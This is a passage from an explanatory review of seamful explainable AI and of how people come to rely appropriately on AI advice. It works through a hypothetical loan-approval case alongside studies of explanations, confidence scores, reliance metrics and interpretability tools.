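Another problem was that participants, though they understood seams fairly quickly, at first found it hard to describe them in a way that helped the user act. They said that comparing expectation with reality made this easier. The results still seem uneven. One loan officer wrote a seam about how much colleagues' agreement with the AI varies over time, which might be true and important but doesn't help an officer decide what to do about the application in front of her. Several participants wanted the card to recommend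 an action, partly to help less experienced staff, and the line about manual review on Nadia's card is an attempt to do this.

Participants also wanted to know how much each seam mattered. One imagined a card that attributed 35% of the system's decision to one seam and 10% to another, so users could deal with the larger one first. Ranking seams by the number of goals they serve doesn't show how much each one matters, because a seam that serves all three goals may affect one application in a thousand, while another that serves only one goal affects one in ten.

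The bank could estimate the impact of the outdated limit fairly easily by counting the rejected applicants with four or five loans and having people review a sample. Estimating the impact of "junior officers treat the result as the decision" would be much harder. Measuring impact would also help identify mistaken seams, because a seam that makes no difference to any application probably doesn't belong on the card.

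Some participants suggested collecting seams in a library that the whole organisation could use. They noted that many of the entries could come from the documents technology companies already write about the limitations of their systems. This seems an easy way to start, and the workshop could then concentrate on seams that nobody has written down.

### Large language models

Ehsan and Riedl argue that large language models make this approach more useful. These models can have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and companies commonly run them on servers where outsiders cannot inspect them. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that, even with full access, a schoolboy who uses ChatGPT for homework would gain much from learning what activates neuron 2142. Explaining a seam to him, such as out-of-date training data, does not require access to the model's internals.

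But someone still has to know about the seam. The bank in the loan case has its own rulebook and maintenance records, so it can discover the outdated limit without an AI specialist. A school that uses a commercial chatbot doesn't have equivalent records and would depend on the company for much of what it needed to know.

A limited search turned up no later study that measured whether Seamful XAI improves people's decisions. The closest user study it found is by Lincroft and colleagues, who applied the idea of seams to the inside of a language model. Their browser tool, PatchLens, shows the words closest to the model's internal states at each layer. Users can also drag an internal state from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. For example, if a user drags a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the location of the Colosseum, the model completes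 the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching tool, in an experiment with 61 non-experts. The results were inconclusive about which group learned more. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of 29 Transformer Explainer users. This suggests people will explore a mechanism if they can manipulate it, but the experiment did not test whether they became better at deciding when to accept a model's answers.

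An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students gives reason for doubt. Using one of the same techniques in a programming notebook, one student looked for gender stereotypes by giving a model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers before the model settled on what was presumably the start of "copilot". The student was not sure how to draw any general conclusion about the model from this, and a Reflection Card would have to contain such a conclusion.

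### Lessons from high-risk organisations

Like Seamful XAI, *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) tried to bring seamful design into AI. It started from the organisational theorist Karl Weick's work on *sensemaking*, which is how people interpret events, especially surprising ones. Weick held that people generally settle for an account plausible enough to let them get on with their work, rather than keep searching for the most accurate one.

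This would explain why a plausible explanation is such a problem for Nadia. "Too many loans" is a believable reason to reject Ahmed, so she has little cause to look further. Kaur and colleagues describe a similar risk for a radiologist who uses a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The model relies partly on markings at the edge of the image that have nothing to do with the disease. A heat map of the areas that influenced the result would show this, but it would also highlight parts of the lungs, and the radiologist might accept those as the explanation. Even if the radiologist noticed the highlighted edges, they might decide that the patient had coughed and moved.

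As a remedy, Kaur and colleagues look to *high-reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which avoid catastrophes despite working in dangerous conditions. People in these organisations are reluctant to simplify problems, keep track of what their systems are doing, and train to recover from failures. Kaur and colleagues think seamful design can encourage the same habits by showing users some of the complexity behind an output and giving them more control. In their example, a doctor who sees a predicted diagnosis also gets a prompt to look at patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis.

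For Nadia, the equivalent would be a few applicants who closely resemble Ahmed but whom Loandao accepted. If they all had three loans or fewer, she might work out the old limit. Unlike a Reflection Card, this does not require anyone at the bank to have found the seam, so it could help with limits the developers did not anticipate. But it would take more of her time, and she could draw the wrong conclusion from a handful of cases. If the accepted applicants also had higher incomes, she might decide that they were accepted because of income.

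Kaur and colleagues have no user study showing which of these outcomes is more likely. They use their scenarios to illustrate Weick's theory and do not claim that it explains the real cases behind the scenarios. Their proposal is best read as a set of hypotheses. One that matters for the design of any card is that people think less carefully about a model's output if they get an explanation before they have had time to reflect. If that is right, Nadia should write down her own view of Ahmed's application before the card appears.

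### A critique from philosophy

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) make a more radical argument in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They object that much of explainable AI treats an explanation as something already inside the model that the right tool can uncover. Drawing on the theorist Karen Barad, they argue that explanations emerge when particular people use particular tools on a model in a particular setting. To show how much the people contribute, they cite researchers who grouped several internal features of a language model under the name "Michael Jordan", although some of those features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners.

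Morreale and colleagues take from seamful design the idea that an interface should show gaps and inconsistencies so that people can interpret them in more than one way. They imagine a musician studying a system that generates music from text. Several classifiers label the system's internal states with musical concepts, and the interface highlights passages where the labels conflict, such as a string part that one classifier labels as melody and another as accompaniment. The musician might then change the labels or invent new ones.

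A Reflection Card instead gives the user a single account of how the system departs from expectations, which is probably what people need in lending. Nadia has to approve or reject the loan, and two applicants with the same finances should not get different answers because their loan officers interpreted an ambiguous explanation differently. The critique also doesn't fit the outdated limit well, since anyone can confirm that limit by comparing Loandao's update history with the rules. It applies better to a seam such as "the model relies too heavily on the credit score", because explanation methods may disagree about what a model relies on. A card that reported only one method's answer would make the seam look more certain than it is. Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is primarily conceptual and that they have not studied such an interface in use.

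Morreale and colleagues also make an ethical argument, which applies more directly to the loan case. Any explanation leaves some things out, and they want its makers to take responsibility for who is entitled to receive it and who can contest it. Ehsan and colleagues define the user as the loan officer, not the applicant, so only Nadia sees the card and can contest the rejection. Ahmed has the most to lose from the outdated limit, but he would learn of it only if she chose to tell him.

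## What knowing a system's limits is worth

A Reflection Card takes effort to write and time to read, so it has to improve Nadia's decisions enough to justify both. The calculation below uses invented figures for Nadia and her bank to show when it could.

### A thousand loan applications

Suppose Loandao assesses 1,000 applications. The rule change affects 200 of them, and Loandao is right on 20% of those. It is right on 95% of the other 800, so it is right on 80% overall. Nadia, deciding alone, would be right on 70% of each group.

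| What Nadia does | Ordinary cases right | Affected cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case herself | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Accepts every output | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Reads a general warning and decides a random fifth herself | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Knows the seam and decides the 200 affected cases herself | 760 | 140 | 900 |

Nadia takes over 200 cases whether she reads the general warning or knows the seam. The warning makes her results worse because 160 of them are then ordinary cases, where Loandao is more accurate than she is. Information about a limit is useful only if it separates the outputs that are likely to be wrong from the rest.

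A card can help without perfectly separating affected cases from ordinary ones. Each affected case that Nadia takes over adds half a right decision on average, and each ordinary one subtracts a quarter, so she breaks even if a third of the cases she takes over are affected. If she picks at random, only a fifth are. With a fairly vague card about applicants with several debts, half might be, which would give 825 right decisions.

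For the card to help, Nadia also has to be more accurate than Loandao in the cases where it is weak. If Loandao were right in 75% of those cases, she would still do better to accept its outputs, and the card would be no use to her even though it was true. The same goes for the doctor whose flu model is right for 70% of children.

If Loandao refused all 200 affected applicants in the loan example and only 40 deserved refusal, the bank could approve all of them and be right 160 times, 20 more than Nadia. That might be reckless if a bad loan costs far more than a lost customer, but the example again shows that fixing a simple seam can be better than showing it to users.

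Even with the card, Loandao's 40 errors in ordinary cases remain. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all errors were random, it would be best to accept all advice from a system more accurate than you and none from a less accurate one. Seams are worth finding because they produce systematic errors.

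### Confidence scores that separate cases

A confidence score could in principle serve the same purpose as the card. If Loandao showed 80% for every case, its scores would be perfectly calibrated on average but wouldn't help Nadia choose between cases, just like the flu model that showed 90% for every patient. Scores of 95% for the ordinary cases and 20% for the affected ones would be just as well calibrated and would lead her to 900.

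The two sets of scores differ in *discrimination*, which here means how well they separate right outputs from wrong ones, not unfair treatment of applicants. Scores can also discriminate without being calibrated. If Loandao showed 99% for ordinary cases and 90% for affected ones, both figures would be too high, but Nadia could still get 900 right once she learned that 90% marked an affected case.

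A well-calibrated model's confidence scores can still mislead someone who has information the model lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove this for decisions with two options. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when the model's confidence and her own both stay the same or rise. In some situations, every policy that fits this assumption falls short of the best one, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sensible guide on average.

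For example, suppose a different model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. It gives 100 applicants a 60% chance and another 100 an 80% chance, and both estimates are accurate.

| Model's score | Nadia is doubtful | Nadia is confident | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 of 50 repay | 30 of 50 repay | 60 of 100 repay |
| 80% | 8 of 20 repay | 72 of 80 repay | 80 of 100 repay |

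If the bank wants to lend whenever repayment is more likely than not, Nadia should lend to the applicants she doubts when the score is 60% and refuse them when it is 80%. This seems backwards, but it could easily happen. At 60%, her doubts may come from a thin credit record that the score already reflects. At 80%, the record is good, so her doubts probably come from information the model doesn't have, such as news that the applicant's employer is closing.

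Someone who trusts higher scores more would never find this policy. The loss is small in this example, since the best policy gets 144 of the 200 decisions right and lending to everybody gets 140. The proof shows that the problem can arise, but not that it is common or serious.

As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose *alignment*, meaning that the chance of repayment never falls as the model's confidence and the person's both rise. Developers can achieve it by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. If only 40% of the applicants Nadia doubts repay, they would no longer get a score of 80%. But Nadia would have to record her opinion before seeing a score, which takes time, and few products are designed that way.

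Alignment should also make a model easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies *regret*, the total value a person loses over a series of decisions compared with the best policy. Without alignment, worst-case regret over *T* decisions grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*), where *H* is the number of confidence levels the person distinguishes and *B* is the number of scores the model can give. With perfect alignment, regret under the paper's method grows no faster than √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), however many scores there are.

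If a user distinguishes three levels of confidence and the model has 100 possible scores, she might have to learn what 300 combinations mean. If the model's scores are aligned with her confidence, she needs only three cut-offs, one for each of her levels. The proofs assume that she learns the right answer after every decision, but a bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

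### The cost of checking

In the thousand-case example, Nadia's own judgement was free but unreliable. Suppose instead she can order a check that always finds the truth but costs *c*, and an error costs *L*. If an output has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it unchecked costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. Nadia should check when *c* is less than this average cost, which means when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*.

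With *L* = 100 and *c* = 15, the threshold is 85%. Ordinary cases are above it and affected cases are far below.

| What Nadia checks | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| A random fifth | 3,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 |
| Everything | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Only the affected cases | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

Without the card, if Nadia knew that Loandao was right 80% of the time, she should check every application, because 80% is below the threshold. Compared with that, checking only the affected cases saves her 8,000 per thousand applications; the saving would be 13,000 only if she would otherwise have checked nothing. The bank should therefore spend no more than 8,000 per thousand applications on finding the seam and showing it.

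Knowing about the same seam can also be worth nothing, because it changes what Nadia should do only if a check costs between 5 and 80. If a check costs less than 5, she should check every case anyway, and if it costs more than 80, she shouldn't check even the affected ones.

Real checks also miss errors. If this check caught 70% of errors and never made a correct output wrong, the threshold would drop to about 79%, and an officer who knew only Loandao's overall accuracy should stop checking altogether.

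People seem to weigh effort against stakes. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer matters more to them, such as when they are writing an email to their boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet. Someone who ignores a system's limit in a low-stakes experiment might therefore act on it at work.

### Measuring reliance

Experimenters usually can't assign a value to each error, so they count right and wrong decisions. Suppose Nadia decides 100 applications twice, before and after she sees Loandao's output. Loandao is right on 80 of them, and her first decisions are right on 70. Her first decisions match Loandao's on 70 applications, 60 of them right and 10 wrong, and she keeps those decisions. On the 30 where they disagree, Loandao is right on 20 and she is right on 10.

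The *over-reliance rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that a user accepts, and the *under-reliance rate* is the share of its right outputs that she rejects. Both rates include cases where she would have reached the same answer alone.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the user switches to Loandao's answer when she was wrong at first and Loandao was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and Loandao was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

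The table compares what Nadia might do if she has no information about Loandao's limits, if she sees a general warning, and if she sees a card that describes a seam.

| Measure | No information | General warning | Seam card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Over-reliance rate | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
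| Under-reliance rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Final agreement with Loandao | 85 of 100 | 79 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Switches after disagreeing | 15 of 30 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Right decisions after disagreeing | 19 of 30 (63%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Right decisions overall | 79 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

Nadia gets fewer decisions right with the warning and more with the card. An experimenter who looked only at how often she agreed with the system would conclude instead that the warning had made her more careful and that the card had done nothing. Her over-reliance rate falls by the same amount with either, so the experimenter can tell them apart only by also counting the right outputs she rejected.

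More generally, people who accept an AI's outputs equally often can get very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Together they could be right in anywhere from a third of cases to all of them, depending on which outputs the person rejects. If the system is right in 80% of cases and the person accepts 80% of its outputs, the range is 60% to 100%.

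Trust is even weaker evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that questionnaire scores for reliance on the AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with its advice, and agreement is itself weak evidence. Combined scores also need careful interpretation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small rise in overall appropriate reliance when the AI gave explanations, but no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

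If the output is a number, researchers often use *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the system's. If Nadia values a house at 200,000, the model estimates 300,000 and she settles on 260,000, the weight is 0.6. This too measures influence, not whether she was right to move.

### Beating both the person and the AI

Nadia and Loandao together get more right than either would alone only with the seam card (83, against 70 for her and 80 for Loandao). Bansal, Wu and colleagues call this *complementary performance* in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They went back to earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy and found that the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help,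 but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People can become more accurate by accepting more answers from a better system, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as complementary performance, which seems too loose for judging whether people can see a system's limits. Nadia could also reach 83 by switching to Loandao's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where it was right and keeping her own in only five of the ten where it was wrong. She would beat Loandao despite accepting half of the errors she could have avoided.

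Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance.

The review also found disagreement over what counts as over-reliance. Ten of the studies use what it calls the traditional view, which would include the ten cases where Nadia and Loandao both started out wrong. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues in excluding such cases. The other two examine whether the AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions. With the seam card, Nadia accepts 55% of wrong outputs on the traditional view, but she gives up a right answer for a wrong one in only 10% of the cases that Schemmer and colleagues count.

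These schemes are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the usual measures assume a single output that is either right or wrong and a clear moment of decision. A student who kept ChatGPT's summary of Ehsan and Riedl's paper but corrected the made-up names would have accepted some of it and rejected the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a text people keep, whether they open its sources, and how they respond to planted errors.

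One proposal is to judge reliance on advice with no agreed right answer by whether the user achieved what they wanted, perhaps weeks later. This is sensible when no other measure is available, but it mixes judgement with luck, since someone who follows poor career advice may still end up in a job they like.

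## Experiments on explanations and confidence scores

An explanation might help people rely on AI appropriately even if it doesn't mention the model's limits. When a model is wrong, the reasons for its answer may look wrong too, which could warn an attentive user. Researchers published the best-known tests of this idea between 2018 and 2022, using models much weaker than today's. The results are mostly discouraging, though they suggest when an explanation can expose an error.

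### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For the reviews, they paid an extra bonus only to participants who scored above 90%, so copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, was not enough to earn it.

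Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest saw an explanation as well. In the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people got 89% right with the score and 88% when they also saw the AI's highlights. These averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong. The table's last column compares people who saw an explanation of the AI's chosen answer with people who saw only its confidence.

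| Task | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone | Effect of the explanation when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 87% | 84% | Accuracy fell |
| Book reviews | 85% | 84% | Accuracy rose by 5% |
| LSAT questions | 67% | 65% | Accuracy fell |

When the AI was right, the same explanations tended to raise accuracy, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Highlights could lead a reader to miss an error. For example, the AI might wrongly call a review positive and highlight its opening praise, and a hurried reader may stop before reaching the complaint at the end. When participants described how they had used the AI, 29 of the answers the researchers analysed mentioned using explanations to read faster, and only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

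The LSAT result warrants more caution because the researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the model chose a wrong answer, participants read a person's best case for it. A faithful account of how the model reached that answer might have been less convincing.

The book review results don't fit the usual summary of this study, which is that explanations help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on the AI less.

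The confidence scores, by contrast, were useful for locating errors. When the researchers divided the 50 reviews in each set into a more confident half and a less confident half, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the less confident half. They then designed an *adaptive explanation*, which gave only the case for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the case for both answers when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they did not get significantly more answers right. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 less confident reviews, so anyone who rejected all 25 answers would have corrected seven errors and made 18 new ones.

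People also liked some explanations that didn't help them. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations written by a researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. This is one reason to be careful with the favourable opinions of Seamful XAI that Ehsan and colleagues collected.

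*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result. People answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence still increased. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time, so they might have done much better by copying it. The published test statistics imply a sample of about 27 people, which is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations. The result is consistent with *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, described earlier. Two studies can't settle whether the older finding holds for current AI systems, but they give little reason to think it doesn't.

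### Knowing when the AI is weak

Confidence scores can change what people do without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people on Mechanical Turk to guess whether Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, each time making their own guess before choosing whether to submit it or the AI's prediction. Some had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction.

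Half of the participants also saw a confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Participants who didn't see this score chose the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw it chose the model's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The designers had hoped for this effect, but participants' final predictions were no more accurate with the score.

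The reason seems to be that people and the AI struggled with the same cases. Working alone, people were right on 65% of cases and the AI on 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. A low score correctly warned participants that the AI might be wrong, but their own guesses were no better. Nadia, by contrast, was more accurate than Loandao in the cases her card identified.

The experiment also contained something close to a seam. For half of the participants, the AI had no information about marital status, the most important of the eight facts. The researchers told these participants so and labelled that row of the table as extra information for them. These participants used the AI about as often as the other half did. That was reasonable, because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83% in testing, but it makes the result weak evidence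 about how people would respond to a limit that mattered more.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a feature-level explanation, a chart with a bar for how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. They hoped people would recognize an uncertain prediction because no bar stood out. But people who saw the chart chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the chart, too few to show that such charts never help. These people did switch to the AI's answer significantly less often than people who saw a confidence score.

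### Seeing inside a simple model

People might catch more errors if they could see the whole model instead of a partial explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model simple enough to print on the screen. One version of the model used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the model's arithmetic and others saw only its prediction. For almost every apartment, the predicted price was the same in all versions.

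The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. This works for ordinary apartments but fails badly for the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers invented as a test. The failure is a seam because the model's assumption no longer holds for that apartment. Unlike Loandao's outdated limit, this seam was visible on the screen to anyone who saw the arithmetic.

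In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the arithmetic corrected the inflated price less than those who did not see it. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to American averages. People who saw the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although everybody would have done better on average by copying the model.

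Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Their estimates were further from the inflated prices, and seeing the arithmetic no longer put them at a disadvantage.

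This is some of the better evidence for seamful design in these experiments, because a single sentence about the case helped people more than seeing the whole model did. But the test was easy, since the sentence appeared only on two invented apartments that the model overpriced, and the experiment's designers knew the model's weakness in advance. The experiment does not show whether people would also have rejected good predictions if the sentence had appeared on unusual but correctly priced apartments.

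The researchers could see how much the model added for a bathroom, so they designed odd apartments that it would misprice. Transparency exposed this seam to researchers who were looking for a way to make the model fail, but not to participants who were trying to price an apartment. Transparency may therefore be more useful in the workshop, where a team works backwards from a breakdown, than on the user's screen.

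### Faith in numbers

People can also be impressed by numbers they don't understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* describes a study in which people with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically, but one gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed only numbers.

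The numbers were *Q-values*, a robot's estimates of how good each available action would be. They do not show why one action is better than another, and the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to. Both groups still put unwarranted faith in them.

The groups had different reasons. People with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking, and one wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". They rated this robot more intelligent although they found it the hardest to understand, so their technical training evidently didn't protect them from this mistake. Many also expected to be able to use the numbers later. Those without a background in AI thought the robot must be clever because they could not understand the numbers.

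*Explainability Pitfalls* calls such unintended harms "pitfalls" to distinguish them from designers' deliberate tricks. The study measured what people thought of robots in videos, so it can't show whether they would have followed a wrong recommendation. It is also weak evidence against confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues expressed confidence as a number of times out of ten, and participants used it sensibly. A bare "0.83" beside a diagnosis might well be more like the robot's numbers.

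### When checking is cheap

The discouraging results may be due to the effort that checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the risk of accepting its answer. In many earlier studies, using the explanation to check the AI took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an argument for an LSAT answer, for example, is about as hard as working out the answer, and only 2% of Bansal and colleagues' LSAT participants reported using the explanations to check the AI.

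Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

A made-up example shows why this could change what people do. If a wrong answer loses 100 points and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, accepting its answer unchecked loses 20 points on average.

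| Strategy in a hard maze | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the AI's exit | 20 |
| Solve the maze alone | 30 |
| Follow the route, and solve the maze only if the route crosses a wall | 10 + 20% of 30 = 16 |

People should check the AI's answer if the route is highlighted and accept it without checking if it isn't. In an easy maze, though, they should check either way, so the explanation makes little difference.

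In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes and had no clear effect in the easy ones, as predicted. The researchers had also expected a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check. A line drawn on the maze, for example, is much easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Over-reliance also fell when a right answer paid more.

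This seems to be the most useful result for designers, because it shows that explanations can expose errors. However, a route through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right. Users can't verify a diagnosis this way if they're told only that sneezing and headache weighed most in it. The simulated AI's explanations also always revealed its mistakes, which isn't guaranteed with real explanation methods.

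Designers may still be able to make some explanations easier to check, like the route. Loandao's explanation gave Nadia the number of active loans, which she could not easily check against anything. If the screen had shown "limit applied: three loans" beside the bank's current limit of five, she would have seen the conflict immediately.

### Making people think first

Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, leaves the AI's explanation unchanged but designs the interface so that users have to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI.

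It also made people accept fewer correct answers, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to use the AI. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably remove the feature, even if it worked. Forced pauses also take time. At two minutes per application, they would add about 33 hours to Nadia's work on a thousand applications.

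Some of the apartment results also suggest that it helps people to make their own estimates first. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw the model. Those who then saw the model's arithmetic were no worse at correcting the inflated prices than those who did not. They may have been more likely to notice the odd apartment because they had already looked at each one without the model. But the researchers had changed several things about the task at once, so we can't be sure of the reason.

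Having people answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't make an uninformative explanation useful. Zhang and colleagues asked people for their own guesses first and made them wait ten seconds before submitting each one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also collected people's answers before showing them the AI's. Explanations did not raise accuracy in either experiment. People can compare their own answer with the AI's, but when the two differ, they still need a way to tell which is right.

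### Showing people a language model's internals

Unlike the apartment model, a language model is far too large to display in full on a screen, so PatchLens, the browser tool from Lincroft and colleagues, shows people small parts of one as it runs. It adapts two techniques from *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its output.

A language model passes text through many layers and normally converts the result into a prediction of the next word only after the last one. The first technique, the *logit lens*, makes this conversion after every layer. It shows roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there, so a user can see how the early predictions change into the final answer.

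A word that appears halfway through may not influence that answer. *Activation patching* tests for influence by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. In the earlier Colosseum example, copying the state was enough to change the answer from Rome to Paris, though the same state may not matter in other sentences.

The trial described earlier, which compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, typically took participants just under an hour. On a 13-question test, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 right answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer right answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. Transformer Explainer may therefore have taught participants considerably more, while any advantage for PatchLens is very likely to be small.

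PatchLens users were far more likely than Transformer Explainer users to write their own prompts, partly because PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. PatchLens users also often borrowed the form of a question from the tutorial. For example, the tutorial asked the model to recall a favourite colour to show that the model has no information beyond its training and the prompt, and one participant then asked about a favourite kind of pet.

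More worryingly, the PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group rated theirs (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), although they answered fewer test questions correctly (57% against 67%). They did worst, and overrated themselves most, on topics that included the difference between a model being confident and being correct. The comparison by topic rests on very few questions, and the gap in self-ratings could be chance. The result is still worth testing again, because it bears on whether seeing inside a model makes people more careful.

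Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about whether teaching people how AI models work changes how they rely on them. In one study, a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the right ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses. The workshop may have worked better because it gave students more practice, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

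### Short tasks and paid participants

Most of these experiments lasted 15 minutes to an hour and paid participants a few dollars. They are good at isolating the effect of one change to a screen, but they can't show whether people learn to use a confidence score over several months or stop noticing it after a week.

Participants in these experiments also had little knowledge that the AI lacked. Zhang and colleagues gave people income statistics to make up for this, but the statistics came from the same data used to train the model. A loan officer who knows her customers might gain more from a low confidence score, because she could use that knowledge instead of the AI's prediction. The experiments may therefore underestimate what experts could do with the same information.

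The stakes were also low, so people may check more carefully at work. Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each review they judged correctly. But participants in both that study and Zhang and colleagues' learned whether they were right after every case, which few people do at work, and they had only one thing to attend to.

Experimenters also sometimes remove the patterns of failure that seamful design is supposed to reveal. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice it doing worse on one kind. This is sensible in a study of effort, but it meant that participants could not learn to expect more errors at a particular solution length.

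## Experiments that tell users where a model fails

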